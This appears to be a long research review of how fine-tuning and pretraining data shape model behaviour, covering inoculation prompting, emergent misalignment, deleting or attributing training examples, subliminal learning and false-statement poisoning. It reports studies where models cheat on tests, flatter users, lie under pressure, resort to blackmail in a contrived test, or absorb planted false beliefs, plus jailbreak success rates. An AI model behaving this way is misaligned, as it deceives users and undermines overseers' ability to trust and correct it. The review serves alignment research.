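Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but changes their prompts. Two papers from October 2025 whose titles both begin *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Daniel Tan and colleagues and the other by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, describe the method. The developer identifies the unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on tests, then adds an instruction asking for it to every training prompt and leaves the answers unchanged. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the instruction, and users get the model without it.

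The proposed explanation is that the instruction to cheat leaves the model with less to learn about cheating. Fine-tuning changes a model to reduce its loss on each example, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability it gives to the training answer y after the prompt x. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-behaved model cheats with probability 0.01 when given the plain task and 0.5 when asked to cheat. Its loss on a cheating answer is about 4.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Because the prompt already asks for cheating, training should push the model less toward cheating in general. The instruction doesn't make the rest of the answer any more predictable, so training can still teach correct syntax or good formatting.

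Tan and colleagues first tested this on harmless data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors prevented broad misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed to prevent it. In another experiment, after researchers taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A parallel lesson about Alice and capital letters worked much less well, so the explanation fits most of the evidence but not all.

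The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, on Taylor's reward-hacking examples, and on odd but harmless tastes in art and music. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%. However, the models kept their narrow habits. A model inoculated against malice still wrote insecure code without being asked, presumably because the instruction described the malice and not the code.

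### What the bad examples taught

Wichers and colleagues measured both skill and conduct, and one of their experiments is probably the clearest evidence that bad examples can be worth keeping. They collected Python problems and gave each one a cheating answer, a function that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value. They then trained the base model Qwen-2-7B on the whole dataset, with an instruction asking for code that passed only the visible test. With two of the four such instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original. A filter would have deleted every example and left the original model unchanged.

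They suggest that the model had learned to follow instructions and write proper code, even from cheating answers. A base model has a lot to learn about both, so the gain may be smaller for a finished assistant. Mixtral Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, also improved with every instruction they tried, but only slightly. The experiment doesn't show that cheating answers are as good for training as correct ones, and a developer who could correct the answers would presumably get better results.

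When half the answers were correct, results were better than the original model's with every instruction. This is weaker evidence, since the correct half could account for the gain.

Another experiment used data with no bad examples, so a filter that examines one example at a time would remove nothing. In each example, a user proposes the right answer to a problem about greatest common divisors, and the assistant praises the user and works through the solution. Because the user is never wrong, a model can learn simply to agree, and Gemma 2B also confirmed wrong answers after training. Most of the instructions stating that the user was correct reduced this sycophancy. They usually reduced accuracy slightly on divisor problems but improved it on a related kind of arithmetic.

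The third experiment trained Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 human-written Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive. For four of the five instructions tested, training with an instruction that asked for abuse produced a less abusive model than ordinary training followed by a request for civility at test time. The replies also scored slightly higher for persuasiveness, but a language model did the scoring and may have rated replies as more convincing because they were polite.

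In the last experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings in the training data, so the model learned a false shortcut. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to this shortcut.

### Where inoculation fails

A developer has to know the unwanted behaviour before training and find an instruction that produces it. Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly each instruction produced the behaviour before training with how well it later protected against it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases, but this way of choosing instructions failed for Qwen-2-7B, which did not follow any of them before training. Small changes in wording also mattered. Telling Gemma to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

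Safety training also makes inoculation harder, because the method requires asking the model to misbehave, and a safety-trained model may refuse. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give bad advice often failed to produce any. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

An inoculated model can also still misbehave under some prompts. Tan and colleagues brought back broad misalignment in one with a system prompt that only described the security of its code. This resembles the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found in models trained on insecure code framed as educational. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked. Their early experiments also suggested that inoculation protects less well as training continues, perhaps because the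 instruction gradually loses its effect on the model.

If every training prompt contains the same instruction, everything a model learns may become conditional on that instruction, including good traits the developer wanted to keep. When good and bad behaviour occur in the same examples, filtering throws away useful training data and may leave only a small clean subset. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes training on that subset with ordinary prompts, so that the model learns the good behaviour unconditionally, and adding inoculation prompts only to the mixed examples.

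### Skill and alignment together

Researchers use the term selective generalisation for getting a model to carry over one lesson from its training data and not another. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested this with 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gives reckless medical, financial or sporting advice. They also made versions with the answers in German, capitals, verse or Shakespearean prose. The style stands for a lesson worth keeping, so a successful method would produce a model that writes in the new style but gives sound advice.

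The researchers hoped to improve on inoculation prompting by preparing the model earlier. During midtraining, they trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode and well everywhere else. They marked this mode with an invented token so that no ordinary prompt would contain it. They then trained the model on the reckless advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

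This reduced the rate of reckless advice from 49% to 21%, and of misalignment on other subjects from 41% to 17%. The model still used the new styles elsewhere. But ordinary inoculation prompting led to a lower rate of reckless advice, about the same misalignment on other subjects, and better transfer of style. The midtraining method was also fragile. It worked poorly on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the results worse. Saying "quarantine mode" in plain English, without the special token, brought reckless advice back up to 51% and misalignment on other subjects to 37%.

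O'Brien and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a skill more useful than a writing style. They rewarded models for both dangerous advice and following precise formatting instructions. Under both kinds of inoculation, the models became better at following instructions and kept most of that ability without the inoculating prompt. But adding formatting instructions to the test questions made the midtrained models noticeably more misaligned, because they had learned to associate misconduct with the format. This barely affected the models trained with inoculation prompting. In a simpler version that rewarded only dangerous advice, however, inoculation prompting failed in at least one training run, so one good run is weak evidence that it works reliably.

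Other methods rely on a small set of examples of good conduct. A developer can mix these into the training data, or use them to hold the model close to its original behaviour:

total loss = task loss + β × drift

Here drift measures how far the model's answers to the good examples have moved from those it gave before fine-tuning, and β sets how much weight drift gets. Raising β should protect alignment but may prevent the model from learning the task. Plotting task performance against alignment for several values of β gives a trade-off curve, and a better method has a curve closer to the corner where both are high.

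Experiments plotted these curves for several methods, using Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and Gemma 2B on the divisor problems. No method reached the corner where the model learns the task without becoming misaligned. Mixing in good examples prevented misalignment only when they were weighted so heavily that task performance fell. The drift penalty did better than more elaborate methods. As with early stopping, the "task" in the medical case was giving bad medical advice, so only the divisor problems involved a useful skill.

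Inoculation prompting has the practical advantage of needing no set of good examples, but it hasn't removed the trade-off. Tan and colleagues found that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capital letters, and they could not explain why. Schreiber and Goldstein say that blocking selected internal features during training gives a better trade-off than early stopping, but someone has to interpret those features for each model, and researchers had tried the method on only two models.

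### How far the results depend on measurement

In nearly all of these experiments, a language model judges the answers. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the critique *Position* showed that misalignment rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned changes. A reported rate such as 20% therefore depends partly on the judge and the threshold.

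The comparison of eight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* was steadier. Its two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, ranked the models in the same order and gave similar scores (0.551 and 0.579 for Ministral-3-14B, for example). Across 15 combinations of thresholds for coherence and misalignment, only neighbouring models with similar scores swapped places.

But two judges can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers compared them with one person's labels on a held-out part of a set of 425 answers. Agreement with the person was about 0.6 for each judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For deception, which had the largest average shift of the eight behaviours, it was 0.44 and 0.36. These figures are rough because they rest on about 22 answers per behaviour, but they suggest that the ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the deception results.

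The choice of questions matters at least as much as the judge. On the eight standard questions, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero, but their discrimination score shifted by 0.18. Models trained on wrong mathematics also had a rate of zero, but their deception score shifted by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who used only those questions could easily conclude wrongly that a dataset was safe to keep.

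Even the best-known result varies between studies. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that 7.5% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with about 20% in the original study. They retrained the model as well as regrading its answers, so the judge may not explain the difference.

Findings also conflict on whether larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that they are, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship, and its least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. But the largest model in that paper had 70 billion parameters, while in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, insecure code consistently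 caused misalignment only in models with an estimated 200 billion or more.

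## Why deleting fine-tuning examples often leaves the behaviour in place

Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually know which of their training examples are bad, because they made them that way. A developer whose model misbehaves has to start from the behaviour and look for the examples that caused it, which may be scattered among hundreds of thousands of similar ones. Training data attribution tries to find them by scoring each training example on how much it contributed to the behaviour. The developer can then delete the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour has gone.

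In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove behaviours by deleting examples from ordinary assistant data, expecting to need to delete only 5% or 10% of the examples. For most of the behaviours they studied, deleting carefully chosen examples worked no better than deleting examples at random.

### How to score an example

The simplest method is to have another language model read every example. Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash score each example from −5 to 5 for how likely it was to encourage a given behaviour, and told it to ignore the topic and look for habits of tone and reasoning.

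A probe uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads a text. Rosser and Lee had a larger model write some answers that showed a behaviour strongly and others that showed its opposite, then fitted a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The classifier supplies a direction w, and an example x gets the score

s(x) = w · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the average activation on that example and μ is the average over all the training examples. A related method compares activations before and after fine-tuning. It first measures how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on questions that bring out the behaviour. A training example scores highly if the activations it produces shifted in the same direction.

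Influence functions estimate how the behaviour would change if one example z counted slightly more in training:

influence of z = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's error on the example and φ is a measure of the behaviour. The two gradients (∇) describe how each changes with the model's weights. The matrix H corrects for some weights being able to move a long way without affecting the fit to the training data. For a language model, H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC.

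Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Influence* that a probe score roughly approximates an influence estimate, leaving out H and several other terms. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simplest probe and 1,161 seconds with influence functions.

### A source that deletion can remove

Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on data where they knew the right answer. They mixed 6,000 harmless chats with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice from one of the datasets that Turner and colleagues built to cause emergent misalignment. For each method, they then deleted half the mixture, retrained the model and asked it the eight standard questions 100 times each.

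| How they chose 6,000 deletions | Finance examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judging model | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

Random deletion lowered misalignment by almost 5 points, even though half of the remaining examples were bad. The influence method's advantage over random deletion is small enough that, with 800 answers per model, it could be due to chance.

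The judge missed 163 finance examples, but they had no measurable effect when mixed with 5,837 harmless chats. Deleting bad examples helps much less when the whole dataset is bad. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* fine-tuned a model on bad career advice alone, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Deleting the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this only to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the data was enough to produce the full rate. The examples differ in influence, but they all produce roughly the same behaviour, and a few hundred of them are enough.

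### Seven habits of an assistant

Rosser and Lee then studied the data used to fine-tune the open model OLMo 3 into an assistant. They used the 7-billion-parameter version and a 1% sample of the data, about 25,000 examples. To save more computing, they trained a small adapter on top of the midtrained model and left the original weights unchanged.

They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

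- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

Few of these count as misalignment, but a developer might reasonably want to change any of them, and would have the same trouble finding the examples that caused it.

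Rosser and Lee deleted the top-scoring 10% of examples for each behaviour, and the top 25% in a second round. At 10%, no scoring method clearly beat random deletion on any behaviour except refusal, and deleting 25% helped little more. Deleting examples by probe score did seem to remove talk of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely become an assistant and scored like the midtrained model on every other behaviour too.

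The hardest result to dismiss concerns how often the model tells users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Rosser and Lee deleted 50 times that many examples, choosing those that scored highest for this behaviour, but the retrained model did so just as often. They also edited the data, removing every bold marker from the training examples, but the model still used bold in just as many of its answers.

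The researchers then trained the midtrained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Six of the seven behaviours still appeared, though the tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides.

Refusal differed from the other behaviours in every test. Deleting the high-scoring examples reduced it, and training on code alone didn't produce it. Rosser and Lee then took the quarter of all 25,000 examples that scored highest for refusal and added it to the coding data, and the model began to refuse.

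### Why the remaining examples are enough

Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning didn't teach most of these habits. OLMo 3's 100 billion tokens of midtraining already included many assistant-like conversations and reasoning traces, and the model may have learned one or more assistant personas from them, along with their habits. Fine-tuning would then only have made the model adopt such a persona more consistently, and almost any example of assistant behaviour can help with that.

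Deletion would achieve little in this case, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose each of the 25,000 examples makes the usual assistant character 1% more likely relative to some alternative. Together they multiply the odds by 1.01 to the power of 25,000. Deleting a tenth of them leaves 1.01 to the power of 22,500, which is still about 10⁹⁷, so the model settles on the same character, with the same habits. In the finance mixture, however, the two halves of the data favour different characters, so deleting the finance examples leaves only data that favours a well-behaved assistant.

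There is some direct evidence for this. When Rosser and Lee began the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay", its usual opening when it reasons like an assistant, its scores moved towards those of the fine-tuned model, closing the whole gap for several behaviours. Refusal didn't rise at all, which suggests that the model did learn it from the fine-tuning examples. They also repeated two of the deletion tests on a version of OLMo that had skipped midtraining, and deletion worked somewhat better, as one would expect if the persona was less fully formed.

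This explanation fits validating feelings less well. Much of the gap remained after the "Okay" opening, so fine-tuning probably did teach some of the behaviour, but deletion still failed. Rosser and Lee consider another explanation, that every example teaches a behaviour very slightly, in a way no scoring method would detect. Their experiments can't rule this out.

The midtrained model gave a usable assistant-like answer only 14.5% of the time. The shortened training raised this to 49%, compared with 98% for the published model. The tests may therefore have partly measured whether the model stayed in its role as an assistant, which any fine-tuning data would improve. The study was small, and full training of a larger model could give different results.

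### Changing the model that wrote the answers

Google DeepMind's interpretability team met the same problem in its Gemini models and described it in a 2026 post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team first tested which stage of training matters for these properties. It took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only had pretraining, gave them only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and compared them with the finished products. The two groups behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat at programming and a large sample of real user prompts, so reinforcement learning seems to have changed little.

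The team warns against assuming that this holds for other model families. One reader suggested in a comment on Google DeepMind's post that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety was simply weak. Another asked how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning and how much from pretraining, but a comparison with finished models can't separate the two.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) reports that filtering supervised fine-tuning examples often doesn't help remove unwanted traits from Gemini, though it should help if the traits come from that fine-tuning. The post follows three traits that Gemini had and a fine-tuned OLMo model lacked: expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

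The team collected several sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. One set was OLMo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others. The team then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, and largely disappeared when other models had. Since the prompts were identical, the answers must have made the difference. Distress, however, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, whichever model had written the answers.

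In one experiment, researchers identified the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date and the 540 where an answer involved roleplay. Starting from the all-Gemini training set, they replaced Gemini's answers to the date prompts with OLMo's, and date confusion went away. Replacing the answers to the roleplay prompts eliminated blackmail. But deleting the prompts instead had almost no effect on either trait.

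Gemini's answers to these prompts were also enough to cause the traits when OLMo's answers filled the rest of the training set, yet deleting them didn't remove the traits. The team's explanation for date confusion resembles Rosser and Lee's. It holds that the trait is strongest in the date examples but fits the character that Gemini's other answers imply. If the date examples are deleted, the model still generalises from this character to dates, whereas replacing them trains it to treat dates differently. Milder versions of the trait elsewhere in the data could produce the same pattern, and the team can't tell which explanation is right.

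Blackmail was easier to transmit than date confusion. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts about harmful requests, fewer than 1% of the total, raised the blackmail rate. However, the model trained on OLMo's answers was slightly less likely to notice that blackmail was possible, so its lower blackmail rate may be partly due to lower ability.

### Subliminal learning

DeepMind's list of possible causes includes subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. A teacher model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the text picks up the trait. The effect is most reliable when both started as copies of the same model.

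Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the standard experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They told the teacher that it loved wolves, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers. Training the student on 10,000 of these lists raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, on questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" Their rough explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which digits it picks, and a student with nearly the same weights can match those digits by taking on the preference.

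Training all of the student's weights, rather than a small adapter, eliminated the effect. Removing the model's usual system prompt before testing reduced it to 12.9%. A developer is unlikely to lose control of a model through number lists like these.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters on bad medical or sports answers until the models gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average. These models then served as teachers by answering 240 harmless prompts, and a separate model removed any answer that seemed misaligned or incoherent. Student models trained on the remaining answers were misaligned 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Many of the prompts asked for advice, so some slightly bad answers may have got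 past the filter. This is less likely with mathematics, but training on the teachers' answers to 7,500 mathematics problems still raised the rate to 25.6%.

In another version, the students read correct reference solutions to the mathematics problems, and the misaligned teachers supplied only their probabilities for each next word. The students still reached 21.8%. The text contained no bad content and nothing the teachers had written, so a filter would have had nothing to delete. Smaller models are commonly trained on another model's probabilities, so the choice of teacher is also a safety decision.

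DeepMind argues that subliminal learning doesn't explain its results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. But different starting weights may not rule it out. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as OLMo's prompts do.

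### Broad shifts from harmless-looking facts

Training data can also mislead a model when every example is defensible on its own. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer them from a free-market point of view. The answers were dry and academic, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning data. Another set answered the same questions from a left-wing point of view.

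GPT-4.1 trained on the free-market answers moved to the right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, while the version trained on left-wing answers moved to the left. Some answers were extreme. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model argued that redistributing power typically takes violence or a credible threat of it. On prompts that probed for hard-right views, the right-trained model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a 0-to-1 scale. It rose by about as much on prompts that probed for hard-left views, so the model had become more extreme in general as well as more right-wing. School mathematics scores stayed within one point of the original model's.

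The model learned from what all 200 answers in this data have in common, rather than from any single faulty one, and it seems to have inferred what kind of person would write them. Tone alone can have a similar effect. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model trained on it challenged users' dangerous delusions less, and its score for doing so fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that even outdated bird names could shift a model's apparent identity.

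Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data helped, but not reliably. The right-trained model remained significantly shifted in two of ten subject areas, while the left-trained model remained shifted in all ten, at about half the original strength. The effect was also much smaller in the open model Gemma 3. A quick precaution is to put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and see which way its answers move. This often predicted the direction of the shift, but it understated the size and missed some shifts altogether.

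### Tracing harm to its source

Deletion has worked better in other studies that used realistic data. *Alignment Forecasting* used predicted misalignment to filter ordinary chat data. On a multiple-choice test with four models, this filtering did at least as well as every alternative, including deleting half the data at random. Kowal and colleagues report that probes worked about as well as influence functions for filtering a real post-training dataset for safety.

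The largest test, *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026), scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 chips. The scores came from a simplified influence estimate that ignores H and uses only the last four blocks of the network. An example scores highly if training on it would push the model's weights in the same direction as training on known unsafe answers.

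They deleted the top-scoring 20% and trained three small models on the rest. They then attacked the models by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random 20% deleted | Judge's 20% deleted | Gradient method's 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
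| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |

Capability scores mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. But when Reddy and colleagues increased the share of data they deleted to 40%, the attack success rate for Llama went back up to 39.0%, presumably because they were now removing examples that made the model safer.

Most of the deleted examples would look harmless to a reader. Simple requests for a Python function and records of crashed programs were more common among them than among the remaining examples. Reddy and colleagues speculate that very direct answers teach a habit of immediate compliance, but they haven't tested this by deleting only the examples with such answers.

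These results may be compatible with Rosser and Lee's. An attack succeeds when the model fails to refuse, and refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could change by deleting examples. Neither study shows that deleting examples can remove a broader character trait.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients could link insecure code to the unrelated misconduct it causes. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely their gradients matched those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. In a misaligned Mistral model, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a misaligned Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%. Before the models were trained on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen, so the method found little or no connection. It could help a developer investigate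 a model that is already misaligned, but it would not have identified the insecure code before training.

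## False statements in training data

Most of the fine-tuning data in the experiments so far showed an assistant doing something wrong. Training on a web page that misstates the capital of France can certainly make a model wrong, but it isn't obvious how it could make the model misaligned, since the page shows no assistant. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the models available at the time on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst, as one would expect if they were imitating human errors. Later large models have reversed that trend.

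### Wrong beliefs, bad actions and dishonesty

"False content causes misalignment" can mean that a model learns something false, that it acts badly as a result, or that it becomes less honest in general, even on subjects the false text did not cover. Only general dishonesty is clearly misalignment. An assistant that recommends a dangerous dose because it learned that the dose is safe is still trying to help, even though it does harm.

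*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inaccuracy from dishonesty. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. The model is inaccurate if that belief is false, and it lies if it states something that differs from its belief in order to make someone accept it. A model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of France, and tells a user so, is therefore inaccurate but honest. The benchmark detects lies by asking about a fact neutrally and then again in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as drafting a press statement. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so better factual scores are not evidence of honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) argues that complete honesty may be achievable, although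 any system that makes many statements will sometimes be wrong.

Wrong beliefs, bad actions caused by those beliefs, and general dishonesty need separate tests, each with a comparison model trained on matching true statements. Consistently false answers to neutral questions would show a wrong belief. If the belief causes bad actions, the model should make worse decisions than the comparison model, and those decisions should improve when the prompt supplies the correct fact. There would be evidence of general dishonesty if the model contradicted its own beliefs more often than the comparison model did, on facts that the training statements didn't cover. This last test isn't always possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition when researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true.

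### How deeply a false claim takes hold

Models can absorb false claims thoroughly. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it maintained the claim when challenged.

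Most of the false beliefs survived both a warning that the model had just learned something false and a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. In separate tests, larger models believed the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were held less firmly. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

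Models typically came to believe the claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none made little difference, which suggests that a model may not discount errors from disreputable sources.

### False capitals

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (October 2026) tested whether a model's answer about a fact predicts the decisions it makes with that fact. They trained eight models on short statements that gave the wrong capital for certain countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching models on true statements. The main experiment used 1,000 false statements per country. The recipe for the smaller Qwen models mixed these with 465 true statements about each of 11 countries, and false statements made up about 35% of the training text, a far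 larger share than any web crawl would contain.

The decision took the form of a guessing game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model never saw the cards. It answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fit its answers. The table gives results for five of the models.

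| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False card picked: true training → false training | Correct card picked: true training → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

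The models nearly always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but seldom used it in the game. This is partly because of the rule, which can correct one wrong answer. But even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answer matched the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% after training on true statements. Much of the rest of the gap may exist because the training text was so uniform. Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence templates, and Slocum and colleagues had found that varying the documents hardly changes a model's direct answers but makes the model much more likely to apply a claim elsewhere.

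Many of the additional errors were answers other than the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it picked the false card only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can select a third city. It would be wrong to call such a model dishonest, because under Ren and colleagues' method, a model that answers neutral questions inconsistently has no belief about the fact and so can't lie about it.

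Direct questions also didn't reveal all of the damage. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so it would have passed a factual check on those. But 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct pick to the false capital came from those 15 cases.

Training on false statements lowered general benchmark scores only slightly more than training on true ones did. Training Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 4.39 points. A model trained on true capitals lost only 0.31 points less, a difference that could be due to chance. In a similar experiment, training on false statements about the spleen lowered the score by 8 points, only 0.2 more than training on true statements did. Most of the loss was probably forgetting caused by narrow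 training.

Removing the false statements from later training did not undo their effect. Qwen models began their answers with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts, and this rose to 146 after 2,048 more training steps without the false statements. Training on the correct capitals restored the models' direct answers but not always their decisions. When false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. After the same correction, models that had never seen the false statements picked the right card 88.4% of the time, and models that had seen both true and false statements did so 82.7% of the time. These results come from three runs per version of the experiment on one family of models, but they suggest that deleting false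 statements before training is safer than correcting them afterwards.

### A false story about arson

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, but less of it. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences of all kinds, and had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of its training text. They compared it with models trained on corrected posts or on neutral text.

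They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The model trained on the false posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Its count ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers across training runs. Only 7 of the 15 false reports included the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8.

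Another experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to false reports of arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the number as 183 but correctly referred to charges led to no false reports of arrests. A fact-checking filter that compared only the figures would therefore have kept passages that caused false reports.

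When the prompt explained the correct legal categories, the models trained on false posts no longer reported arrests in any of their 12 answers, though three answers still gave the wrong number of charges. This suggests that the earlier answers came mostly from a false belief, because a model disposed to mislead would probably not have changed its account.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining

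In the best-known pretraining experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues altered the Pile, a popular public training dataset. According to the technology site TechSpot, they had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three medical topics. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation about that topic and more harmful content on unrelated medical subjects.

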